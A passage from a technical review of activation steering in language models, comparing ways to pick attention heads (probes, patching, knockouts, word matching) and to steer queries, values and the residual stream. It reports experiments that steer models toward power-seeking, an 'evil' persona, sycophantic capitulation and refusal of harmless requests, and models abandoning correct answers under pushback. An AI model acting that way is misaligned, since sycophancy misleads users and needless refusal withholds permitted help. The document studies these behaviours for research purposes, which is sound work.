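
Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, keep this approach but replace the linear classifier with small neural networks, in case a behavior shows in a head only as a nonlinear pattern. For each head, one network compresses the output into a short sequence of codes. Two more networks learn which sequences are typical of truthful and of untruthful answers. The score of an answer x is

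r(x) = log p_truthful(x) − log p_untruthful(x)

and the head's rank depends on how often a truthful answer scores higher than an untruthful one. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads if they run one after another.

The two methods chose almost entirely different heads in Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA after steering 48 heads with difference-in-means vectors:

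| Model | No steering | Linear probes | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

Zhan and colleagues report an improvement of up to 81.5% over linear probes. That figure comes from Qwen, where steering the heads selected by the probes gave worse results than no steering. On that model, their own method improved on no steering by 4.2 percentage points.

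With the strength per head fixed, steering more heads in Llama 2 Chat raised accuracy from 30.9% with one head to 39.8% with 30, but steering all 1,024 lowered it to 17.8%. Each additional head increased the total strength of the intervention, so steering all of them more gently might have worked better.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

A probe can succeed on a head that has no influence on the response. Activation patching tests the influence directly. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, adapt it to behaviors that are spread over a whole response, such as writing in verse:

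1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, such as a question with the instruction to answer in prose and the same question with the instruction to answer in verse. Save the model's response to each.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt.
3. Score the head by how probable the verse response has become relative to the prose response:

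score = log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

4. Repeat this for every head and every pair of prompts.

Suppose the score is −90 without patching, −60 with head A patched, and −88 with head B patched. Head A ranks higher. Subtracting the unpatched score from the other two gives the effects of the patches, 30 and 2, but doesn't change the ranking.

The drawback of patching every head is the amount of computation it takes. With 1,024 heads and 50 pairs of prompts, it requires 51,200 patches, and the model has to score two responses after each one.

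Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from gradients. Let M be the score, a the head's output on the original prompt, and δ the change that the patch would make. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect and the estimate as

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M · δ

The gradient ∇M says how fast the score changes as each number in a changes. If the output is a single number, the gradient is 0.5 and the patch adds 4, the estimate is 2. One backward pass gives the gradient for every head, so each pair of prompts needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print δ with the opposite sign, probably by mistake, since that would put the most useful heads last.)

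The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate throughout the patch. *AtP* (2024) describes how this fails when attention is saturated, meaning one token already has nearly all the weight. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 10 and 0, which gives the first a weight of 0.99995. If a patched query lowers the first score by 20, almost all the weight moves to the second token. But the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a change of only 0.0009. The paper's fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for the steps after it. The fix matters most for ranking queries or keys. The gradient estimate can also miss a head whose positive and negative effects cancel.

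Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They correct for it with a second-order term:

corrected estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. If the first term is 2 and the second is −1.5, the corrected estimate is 0.5. They use the ratio of the second term's size to the first's, 0.75 in this example, as a warning sign that the simple estimate is unreliable. The correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, so they recommend applying it only to heads with a high ratio. A version that divides the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

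Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that attribution patching's error for a given head tends to recur across prompts for the same task. They measure some effects exactly, learn each head's typical error and subtract it from later estimates. For attention heads on factual questions, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. But they project that it could take a few thousand prompts for the method to save more computation than the exact measurements use. Someone with 50 prompt pairs would do better to rank all the heads by attribution patching and then patch the top few dozen exactly.

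### Knockouts and self-repair

A knockout replaces a head's output with zeros. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues score knockouts with the same formula as activation patching. Knockouts take about as much compute as patching but don't need activations from a second prompt. They measure how much the model's current response depends on a head. This is a poor way to choose heads for steering a response from prose to verse, because a head that could introduce verse may do very little on the prose prompt.

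Knockouts can also underestimate a head's importance because of self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the missing output. Suppose two heads can each raise the score of the word "sorry" by 3, but the second does so only if the first hasn't. Removing only the first head changes nothing because the second compensates, and removing only the second changes nothing because it was inactive. Both heads therefore appear to have no importance, although removing them together would lower the score of "sorry" by 3. Normalization can add to the effect, because removing an output that lengthened the residual stream makes everything else larger after normalization.

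Later heads can also counteract a patch. They would probably counteract a steering vector in the same way, so the net effect that patching measures is the relevant one for choosing where to intervene.

### Heads that write particular words

*LocUS* ranks heads by how closely their outputs match words associated with the behavior:

1. Collect texts with and without the property, and list about 140 words that are much more common in one group than in the other.
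2. Look up each word's direction in the unembedding matrix.
3. Project a head's outputs to the width of the residual stream and normalize them. Then find the 50 word directions that together reconstruct them best across all the examples.
4. Score the head by the share of its output that these directions explain:

score = 1 − ‖Y − UC‖² / ‖Y‖²

5. Keep the heads whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average.

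The columns of Y are the head's outputs on the examples, the columns of U are the 50 word directions, and C holds the amount of each direction. In models with about 1,000 heads, the rule kept between 32 and 49 of them. The method also restricts each head's steering vector to directions associated with the listed words. A full experiment took about half an hour on one high-end GPU.

The scores are low. For sentiment in movie reviews, the top head in DeepSeek 7B scored 0.111, so the chosen words explained about 11% of its output. The first words selected for it were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which reflect the subject of the reviews more than their sentiment. The second-ranked head's words included "terrible", "great" and "wonderful". Someone using this method should read the word lists before steering. The researchers removed overly general words by hand in some of their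 toxicity tests.

The fairest comparison with probes uses the same number of heads and leaves out the restriction on the vector. The table shows how often the models' answers were toxic, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in parentheses:

| Model | No steering | Heads chosen by probes | Heads chosen by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% (7.2) | 10.2% (8.1) | 0.3% (13.0) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.1% (10.7) | 33.2% (11.0) | 3.6% (12.8) |
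| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% (9.4) | 14.5% (9.8) | 1.6% (12.1) |

The researchers chose each steering strength to minimize toxicity, provided that perplexity at most doubled and MMLU fell by no more than 1%. Steering the heads chosen by words raised perplexity more, so part of their advantage may come from stronger steering. But weak steering wouldn't explain why the heads chosen by probes made two of the models more toxic when steered. *LocUS* reports that probes were accurate on a wide range of heads, while only a few heads wrote strongly toward the relevant words.

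Word matching works only for behaviors that differ in vocabulary. On sycophancy, selecting heads this way worked better than selecting them with probes in DeepSeek but slightly worse in Mistral, and no method helped Llama. The score can also miss heads that influence the response through later layers instead of directly promoting relevant words. Izawa and colleagues' score measures how closely the heads in one layer align with the steering vector, so it doesn't depend on vocabulary.

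For 1,024 heads and 50 pairs of prompts, the approximate costs are:

| Ranking method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | 100 runs of the model and 1,024 small classifiers |
| REAL | 100 runs and about 14 hours of training |
| Activation patching | 51,200 patches, with two responses to score after each |
| Attribution patching | 100 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Knockouts | 51,200 knockouts, with two responses to score after each |
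| Word matching | Under half an hour on one GPU |

### Generative Causal Mediation

Generative Causal Mediation is Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' name for ranking heads by their effect on the probability of whole responses. They compared activation patching, attribution patching and knockouts with linear probes and random selection on three tasks:

- **Refusal:** make the model refuse harmless requests, using pairs such as instructions for planting a flower and for planting a bomb.
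- **Sycophancy:** make the model criticize a haiku that the user says they love, using pairs in which the user loves or hates the poem.
- **Verse:** make the model answer in verse when the prompt asks for prose.

The experiments used SOLAR 10.7B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B, with 50 pairs of prompts per task. Each combination of model, task and ranking was tested with three steering methods, twelve shares of heads from 1% to 100%, and ten strengths, for 16,200 settings in total. A response counted as a success only if a grading model gave it full marks for showing the behavior, for relevance and for fluency. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 82% to 95% of the checked responses, depending on the criterion.

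The table shows average success rates. The first three rows are for SOLAR with difference-in-means vectors, and the last covers all models, tasks and ways of steering:

| Task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Linear probes | Random heads | Knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Verse | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
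| All experiments | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Attribution patching did as well as the exact method with a tiny fraction of the compute, so it is the better default. Heads chosen by knockout did no better than random heads overall, though they beat heads chosen by probes on two of SOLAR's tasks. The experiments don't show how much of the knockout method's weakness comes from self-repair.

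These averages include settings that nobody would use, such as a strength of 10 on every head, so they reflect how reliably a ranking works across settings more than how well it can work. With a well-chosen strength, steering at most 5% of the heads reached a success rate of at least 80% in every case except refusal in SOLAR. The best difference-in-means result with fewer than 10% of heads used 6% to 9% of them in seven of the nine combinations of model and task.

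The choice of ranking also mattered more for some ways of steering than for others. With difference-in-means vectors, at least one of the three causal rankings beat the baseline (probes or random heads) in 17 of 18 comparisons. That fell to 14 when the researchers overwrote each head's output with an average, and to 8 with a trained intervention. With three rankings, the causal methods had three chances to win each comparison.

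### How much the choice of heads matters

The sycophancy task was so easy that steering a random 3% of heads succeeded every time on the familiar prompts. The task also tests something narrower than sycophancy. The steering vector comes from the difference between users who hate a haiku and users who love it, so a steered model may give harsher feedback because it is responding as if the user hated the poem, which could still be sycophantic.

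On some models and tasks, steering all the heads at once worked as well as steering a selected few. Steering all heads sometimes made answers less relevant or fluent, but at a strength of 1 it lowered MMLU scores very little, while steering the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to lower them most. A small set usually needed a higher strength, so steering fewer heads was not a gentler intervention.

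Success on new prompts was less consistent, ranging from 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse. The researchers chose the heads, vectors and strengths on the original 50 pairs, so the high success rates on those pairs overstate what a user should expect.

These results bear on an older dispute about whether locating a fact inside a model helps to edit it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact didn't predict where an edit would succeed. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reply that locating a behavior did help in their experiments, since patching found better small sets of heads than probes or random selection did. But they concede that control may not require finding the right heads, because steering all of them can also work. They expect locating them to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they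 didn't test this.

### Reading a behavior and changing it

Steering a head may not change a behavior even if a probe can read the behavior there, as with the layers in Wang and colleagues' emotion experiment. Every head receives a copy of the residual stream, so once one component has added information about a property, many later heads can carry traces of it. A probe may succeed on all of them, even if the model's response depends on only a few. In the re-labelling study, for example, steering the Llama heads that probes ranked best had no effect.

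The same gap appears between directions at a single site. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference-in-means vector, Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction avoids coordinates that vary a lot. With a large one, it approaches Δμ. Suppose the groups differ by (1, 1), but the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. With λ = 0, the direction is proportional to (0.01, 1). That makes a good probe because it ignores the noisy coordinate, but a push along it hardly changes the first coordinate, where the groups differ just as much.

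Researchers tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. They set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 cases, the results fit their prediction that the best directions for steering are closer to the difference in means than the best directions for probing. *Inference-Time Intervention* had also found that steering with a probe's direction worked less well than steering with the difference in means.

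Probes can still help narrow a search in some models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers in two speech-recognition models. In HuBERT, the accuracy of a probe for the speaker's age had a correlation of 0.64 with the benefit of steering, and the two peaked in neighboring layers. In Whisper, there was almost no correlation for the speaker's sex or gender (0.004), and the peaks were 14 layers apart. A probe's confidence on a single prompt can also fail to predict the effect of steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between the two on medical questions.

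One explanation, from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is that a layer can contain a concept in a form that doesn't align with the unembedding matrix, so adding a difference-in-means vector there won't make the right words more likely. But steering doesn't always require this alignment, since Cheng and colleagues' refusal vector worked even though it aligned with relevant words only after passing through a later head.

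Some properties may be readable even when no site is useful for changing them. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested several kinds of vector for steering models toward correct reasoning, at different components and token positions. None consistently produced more correct final answers on held-out problems, and steering at more positions mainly increased the number of problems on which the models did worse. A direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning doesn't necessarily supply the missing steps of a calculation.

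## Steering a few heads compared with steering the whole stream

Two 2026 studies compared steering a few selected heads with steering the residual stream in the same models. Izawa and colleagues controlled personas, and Genadi and colleagues tried to stop models from abandoning correct answers. Steering heads worked better in both studies. But head steering also used different vectors, different push lengths and, in one study, a much larger search, so the choice of site may not explain the better results.

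### Three heads for six personas

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward or away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and "loser", a persona that expects to fail. They computed the steering vectors from 20 questions asked under contrasting system prompts and tested them on 20 new questions.

To find the right layer, they extracted a difference-in-means vector at the input and output of every attention block and MLP, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different layers. In Qwen, the direction of the stream's vector changed sharply where layer 20 adds its attention output, then stayed nearly constant to the end. In Llama, this happened at layer 14. When they steered one output at a time with α = 2.5, only the attention outputs of these layers raised the traits substantially, except that hallucination in Qwen responded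 at layer 19. Steering MLP outputs had little effect at any layer.

They then ranked the heads in that layer by a head contribution score:

sᵢ = (vᵢ W_O,ᵢ) · v_attn

Head i's score is the dot product of its projected vector, W_O,ᵢ vᵢ, with v_attn, where vᵢ is the difference-in-means vector of the head's output, W_O,ᵢ is the head's slice of the output projection, and v_attn is the vector for the whole attention output. Since v_attn is the sum of the projected head vectors, the scores add up to its squared length. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), which sum to (4, 0). Their scores are 12, 8 and −4, for a total of 16. The third head is anti-correlated, since its contribution points opposite to the combined direction.

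Heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20 stood out across traits, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. For hallucination in Qwen, the researchers instead used three heads in layer 19. Ranking by cosine similarity instead of the dot product gave the same heads, so they didn't score highly merely because their output vectors were long. The Llama numbering needs checking before reuse, because the paper lists both a head 0 and a head 32 in a layer with 32 heads.

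Zeroing the selected heads weakened the personas, while zeroing random heads didn't. In Qwen, the researchers removed high-scoring heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, and coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect, changed little. These results support the ranking, but the researchers removed heads from several layers, so the test doesn't show that three heads produce a persona on their own.

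The main experiment compared five sites in the chosen layer. The researchers either added a trait under a neutral system prompt or subtracted it under a prompt that asked for it, for 12 conditions per model. They gave each site a Pareto score, which is the average trait level reachable with coherence above 80. The three heads scored highest in 11 conditions in Qwen and 9 in Llama, where the exceptions all involved adding a safety-related trait. Steering the stream after the MLP reduced coherence fastest. For adding humor in Qwen, the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the stream after attention and 17.8 for the stream after the MLP.

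The paper also gives a more pessimistic version of the score, based on the lower edge of each curve. These are its averages over the six traits, where a higher score for removal means less of the trait:

| Site | Qwen, adding | Qwen, removing | Llama, adding | Llama, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP | 24 | 72 | 25 | 49 |
| Stream after attention | 29 | 79 | 31 | 63 |
| Attention output | 31 | 76 | 25 | 71 |
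| Three heads | 39 | 88 | 36 | 92 |
| Three heads plus anti-correlated heads | 28 | 77 | 18 | 61 |

The advantage varied between traits. For adding humor in Qwen, the three heads scored 41 on this version, while the stream and the attention output scored between 11 and 13. For adding passion, all of these sites scored between 90 and 93.

### Keeping a correct answer when the user objects

Genadi and colleagues measured how often Gemma-3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B dropped a correct answer after the user expressed doubt. They trained probes to distinguish dialogues where the model gave in from those where it didn't. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate and the best on an MLP was 97.3%, while only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers had accurate probes. In the pair of dialogues printed in the paper, only the model's second reply differs, so a probe could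 do well just by recognizing an apology.

They steered with the probes' directions instead of difference-in-means vectors:

h + ασw/‖w‖

Here w is the probe's direction and σ is a scale factor. (In *Inference-Time Intervention*, which used the same formula, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along w.) The table gives accuracy before and after the user's challenge, and the sycophancy rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned:

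| Method | Gemma: before | Gemma: after | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: before | Llama: after | Llama: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 62.8% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 58.5% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Heads | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| Stream | 51.8% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 52.4% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| MLP | 50.0% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 53.8% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
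| Heads, random direction | 50.0% | 42.7% | 45.1% | 54.2% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| MLP, random direction | 54.2% | 45.1% | 42.6% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 44.7% |

Steering heads gave the highest accuracy after the challenge in both models. In Llama, the system prompt's accuracy was within about one percentage point of that. Steering the stream or the MLP in Llama lowered the sycophancy rate no more than steering the heads in a random direction did, so those reductions may have little to do with the probes.

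The percentages appear to come from 164 test questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA, which makes it possible to work out the counts:

| Outcome after the challenge | Gemma, no steering | Gemma, heads | Llama, no steering | Llama, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 35 of 86 | 31 of 90 | 44 of 85 | 21 of 84 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 78 | 29 of 74 | 20 of 79 | 18 of 80 |

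Steering heads in Gemma reduced the number of abandoned correct answers by only four, which could easily be chance. More than half of the gain in accuracy after the challenge came from answers that had been wrong at first. The Llama result is stronger evidence that steering heads reduces sycophancy, because the number of abandoned correct answers fell by more than half with almost no loss of useful corrections.

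The Llama result was weaker on a different split of TruthfulQA, graded by a different model. With the same heads and strength, accuracy after the challenge rose only from 36.0% to 39.6%, while Gemma's rose from 36.0% to 45.7%. On MMLU questions, steering heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. The system prompt did about as well in Llama (58.3%). The researchers didn't test steering the stream or the MLP on these questions.

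They suggest that steering works by reducing the model's attention to the user's objection, because the heads with the most accurate probes attend mostly to the later part of the dialogue. But adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change where that head attends. It can change attention only in later layers, and the study doesn't measure whether it does. In the *T. rex* example, the steered model still apologizes for its answer but keeps it.

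### Does steering the stream amplify noise?

The residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers, including information about facts, places and times. Izawa and colleagues explain their result by arguing that steering the stream amplifies this unrelated "noise".

But adding a constant vector to the stream doesn't multiply what is already there. Steering heads is also no different in this respect, since it too adds a constant vector to the stream. For the three heads in Qwen, that vector is

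αz = α(v₃W_O,₃ + v₅W_O,₅ + v₂₈W_O,₂₈)

and every later component receives this change too. Four of the five sites that Izawa and colleagues compared therefore add a constant vector at the same point, between attention and the MLP. They differ only in the vector:

attention-output vector = z + the other heads' differences

stream vector = attention-output vector + differences from all earlier layers

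The fifth site, the stream after the MLP, receives its vector slightly later, and that vector also includes the MLP's difference.

The equivalence is exact in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, apart from rounding. Gemma 3 has the same extra normalization as Gemma 2, which limits how far steering the heads can move the stream. This could partly explain why head steering behaved differently in Gemma.

The noise explanation can still be right about the steering vector. Suppose z is (3, 0) and the rest of the stream vector is (1, 4), where the first number tracks the persona and the second tracks something irrelevant. The full stream vector is then (4, 4). Steering with z at α = 4 moves the persona number by 12 and leaves the irrelevant number unchanged. Steering with the full stream vector at α = 3 moves both numbers by 12.

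*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* provides evidence that such contamination matters. The method removes directions that vary for reasons unrelated to the target concept, and it beat every other steering method in all 12 model and task combinations. When the researchers mixed an unrelated topic into the training examples, ordinary steering lost 46% of its effect, while the cleaned vector lost 12%. This supports cleaning the vector, but the experiment didn't include a comparison with steering heads.

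The persona results only partly fit this explanation. If differences from earlier layers were the main source of noise, the attention-output vector should consistently beat the stream vector, because it leaves those differences out. In the table of averages, it did better in two columns and worse in two. Leaving out the other heads in the same layer as well produced the consistent improvement. Adding the anti-correlated heads back made results much worse, but those heads oppose the persona, so they aren't just unrelated noise.

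Some of the damage also seems to come from too much of the trait itself. The researchers noticed that incoherent answers often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. They suggest that strong steering had amplified emotional intensity. Unrelated content in the vector also doesn't obviously explain why coherence fell faster when they added the vector than when they subtracted it.

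At the same α, the three-head vector may move the stream less than the full stream vector does. The Pareto score reduces this problem by comparing many strengths, but the spacing between them still matters. If the three-head vector has length 4 and the stream vector has length 20, raising α by 0.5 lengthens the push by 2 for the heads and by 10 for the stream. Head steering is then tested at more settings where the text stays coherent, and the score is based on the best of them. Izawa and colleagues don't report the lengths, but they say that trait scores rose more gradually when they steered heads.

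Push size is harder to rule out as an explanation in Genadi and colleagues' study, because the main table gives one setting per site. In a separate test on Llama's MLPs, they kept α at −10 and steered one, two or four layers. Accuracy after the challenge fell from 41.5% with one layer to 38.4% with two and 36.0% with four. The total push grew as they added layers, which could explain the decline.

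Izawa and colleagues tested slightly more strengths for the heads (13) than for the stream (11), which could have given the heads a small advantage. Their choice of layer could also have favored the heads, especially in Llama, where they had steered the stream at a different layer in earlier tests. But in Qwen they used the same layer as in those tests for every trait except hallucination, and steering the heads still worked better in nearly every comparison.

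The imbalance is more serious in the sycophancy study. Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength, and the selected heads could come from several layers, but they mostly steered the stream and the MLP one layer at a time. The single MLP layer that reached 41.5% in the separate test did better than the 39.8% in their main comparison, so the main comparison didn't use their best MLP result.

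Steering only a few heads can still hurt a model's performance. *COMPASS* (2026) steered the heads whose activations best distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 500 math problems fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. But steering heads chosen by their effect on the output improved accuracy.

A better vector is the most likely explanation for the persona results in Qwen, though the finer spacing of steering strengths may also have helped. The sycophancy results don't show how much of the effect comes from the quality of the vectors and how much from the larger search.

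### How to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would add the three-head vector z directly to the stream and compare it with the ordinary stream vector at equal lengths. The function vectors described earlier combine the outputs of several heads in the same way. In Qwen's layer 20, the test could go as follows:

1. Add αz to the stream just after attention, and check that the output matches steering the three heads. A mismatch beyond rounding error would mean a mistake in the code.
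2. Scale z and the stream vector to the same length, and test both at the same closely spaced series of lengths. *Steering Awareness* (2025) matched lengths in this way to compare methods of extracting vectors.
3. Subtract z from the original stream vector, and test the remainder at those lengths too. If the remainder is mostly noise, it should damage coherence without producing much of the persona.
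4. Remove unrelated variation from the stream vector, and test the cleaned version.
5. Test random vectors of the same lengths, a control that *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses to measure the damage from any push of a given size.
6. Repeat the comparison with the best layer for each vector and the same number of trials.

The results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely source of the heads' advantage |
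|---|---|
| The stream vector matches z at equal, closely spaced lengths | Push size or the spacing of strengths |
| z still wins, but cleaning the stream vector closes the gap | Unrelated content in the stream vector |
| The gap closes when each vector gets its best layer and an equal search | Unequal search |
| z wins in every comparison | A better direction that the cleaning method didn't recover |

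To test this for sycophancy, the researcher would need to add a separate head-derived vector at each layer that contains selected heads, and compare the result with adding ordinary stream vectors at the same layers. Llama 3.2 would be the better model for this test because it has no extra normalization between the heads and the stream.

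## Queries, keys, values and the key-value cache

Unlike steering a head's output, steering its queries can change which tokens the head attends to. Torop and colleagues tested whether this gives better control by steering queries, values or both in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and comparing the results with those from steering at seven other sites.

### Sixteen tests of queries and values

Torop and colleagues ran eight tests on each model. In six, they steered the model toward or away from power-seeking, wealth-seeking or corrigibility, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 4. The other two tested truthfulness, one with multiple-choice questions and one with open questions.

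A high corrigibility score sounds desirable, because in AI safety a corrigible system is one that lets its developers correct it. But this test set asks the model to accept changes to its goals that would often make it less helpful, honest or harmless. An answer scores 4 if the model agrees without considering any ethical risk, and 1 if it clearly refuses. Developers would often want to suppress this behavior, but promoting it is a hard test of a steering method because chat models tend to resist. The table gives average scores for promoting it:

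| Site | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 1.56 |
| Block output | 2.78 | 2.45 |
| MLP input | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| MLP output | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| Attention input | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| Queries | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Values | 2.93 | 3.17 |
| Queries and values | 3.49 | 3.61 |

The 13 wins out of 16 mentioned at the start combine the results of three variants, which gave them three chances to win each test. Steering queries and values together was enough to beat all seven rival sites in 12 tests. The three variants' only losses were in Gemma, where steering the MLP output was best at suppressing power-seeking and steering the attention output was best at suppressing wealth-seeking. Steering the attention input won on open questions about truthfulness, with 90.5% of answers both true and informative, compared with 86.4% for queries and values together.

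The half-point lead over the attention input in the Llama column is too large to be chance, given the spread of scores on 179 questions. But on truthfulness, each of the three wins over the best rival was by only two to four questions out of 243.

The truthfulness score counts only answers that are both true and informative, so it can rise even when the share of true answers does not. Without steering, 80.7% of Llama's open answers were true but only 65.0% were informative, since "I don't know" counts as true but not informative. Steering the block output raised the combined score from 46.1% to 77.0%, mostly because the model answered more often, while the share of true answers fell slightly to 78.2%. Only steering the attention input, the values, or the queries and values together raised Llama's share of true answers.

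Steering queries alone was unreliable. In Gemma, it raised power-seeking only from 1.62 to 1.73. In Llama, it did better than steering values on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness (84.4% against 79.0%) but much worse on open ones (65.8% against 83.1%). Torop and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer, so redirecting attention can help the model pick it. An open question contains no answer to copy, and steering queries can't supply one. As noted earlier, refusal steering barely depended on redirecting attention.

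### Value steering is head-output steering with another vector

Adding a constant vector to a head's values has the same effect as adding it to the head's output. Value steering scored higher than head-output steering in Llama's corrigibility test (2.93 against 2.59), so the difference must have come from the vectors, their strengths and the choice of heads.

One possible reason is that averaging dilutes the difference between the two groups of examples in the head output. Torop and colleagues extract both vectors at the last token of an example, which belongs to the answer. The value there depends on that token's own activation, while the head output averages values from all the tokens the head attends to. Those include the tokens of the question, which is the same in both groups. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

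Torop and colleagues instead motivate their method with classifier accuracy. They built a simple classifier from the difference-in-means vector of every query, value and head output, and found that a larger share of the classifiers were highly accurate for queries and values than for head outputs. But keys also beat head outputs on this measure, even though steering every key has no effect according to the paper's equations. High classifier accuracy is therefore a poor argument for steering queries or values, and the steering results are better evidence.

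### One strength or two

The attention input was the best of the seven rivals in 10 of the 16 tests. As explained earlier, steering it is equivalent to steering every query and value in the layer at one shared strength (only approximately, in models with rotary position embeddings). Torop and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that this holds for the very vectors that a researcher would extract at each site. Call the difference-in-means vector at the attention input z. Averaging and matrix multiplication can be done in either order, so the vectors extracted from the queries and values are

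query vector = z W_Q,  value vector = z W_V

Adding αz to the attention input shifts the queries and values by exactly α times these vectors.

If queries and values share one steering strength, the lower of their two limits applies to both. For example, if the text breaks down when the value strength passes 0.5 or the query strength passes 2.5, the query strength also has to stay at or below 0.5.

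The measurements fit this account. The attention input and the values reached their degradation points at about the same strength, while queries tolerated strengths three to eight times higher. For promoting corrigibility in Llama, the search selected a strength of 0.214 for the attention input. When queries and values had separate strengths, it selected 1.49 for queries and 0.171 for values.

Part of the improvement came from steering only selected heads (251 of 1,024 sets of queries and 70 of 256 sets of values). But when Torop and colleagues steered the queries and values of every head, this was still better at promoting corrigibility than steering the attention input in both models. This comparison is the clearest evidence for separate strengths, because both methods use the same vectors.

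Steering queries and values together also takes more tuning, because each has its own strength. For these behaviors, Torop and colleagues first found the best strength for queries alone and for values alone, then tested ten pairs of strengths in that same ratio. Other ratios might work better.

### How query steering can make a model ignore its prompt

Torop and colleagues' grader checks only for broken text, so it may have missed other damage when queries appeared to tolerate steering well. Luo and colleagues found that query steering can make a model overlook facts in its prompt while still writing fluently. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking and gave it grade-school math problems. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the model must find the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza wasn't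 provided. On 100 such problems, steering at a fixed strength lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. The steered model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11% of its answers, while the unsteered model never did.

Their explanation starts from how narrowly heads attend. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. The exponent in the earlier formula for query steering is the change in the gap between two tokens' scores. For a focus token a and a tail token b, it is

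gap change = α v · (k_a − k_b) / √d_head

If this is negative, attention moves from the focus token toward the tail. When Luo and colleagues added the power-seeking vector at a strength of 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generation step as one case.

Removing every part of v that affects the score gaps between tokens would remedy this, but it would also remove the steering, because query steering acts only through those gaps. Even removing only the directions that accounted for 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness.

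### Removing only the harmful part

Luo and colleagues instead protect only the gaps between focus and tail tokens. Their method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), leaves the vector free to move attention from one focus token to another. Write δ for a difference k_a − k_b between a focus key and a tail key. Squaring the gap change and averaging over many such pairs gives

average squared gap change = α² v M vᵀ / d_head,  where M = average of δᵀδ

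The matrix M records the directions in which focus keys differ from tail keys. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue says how much of the difference lies along one of them. SKOP takes the largest eigenvalues until they account for 90% of the total, then removes the corresponding directions u₁, …, u_p from the vector:

v′ = v − Σᵢ (v · uᵢ) uᵢ

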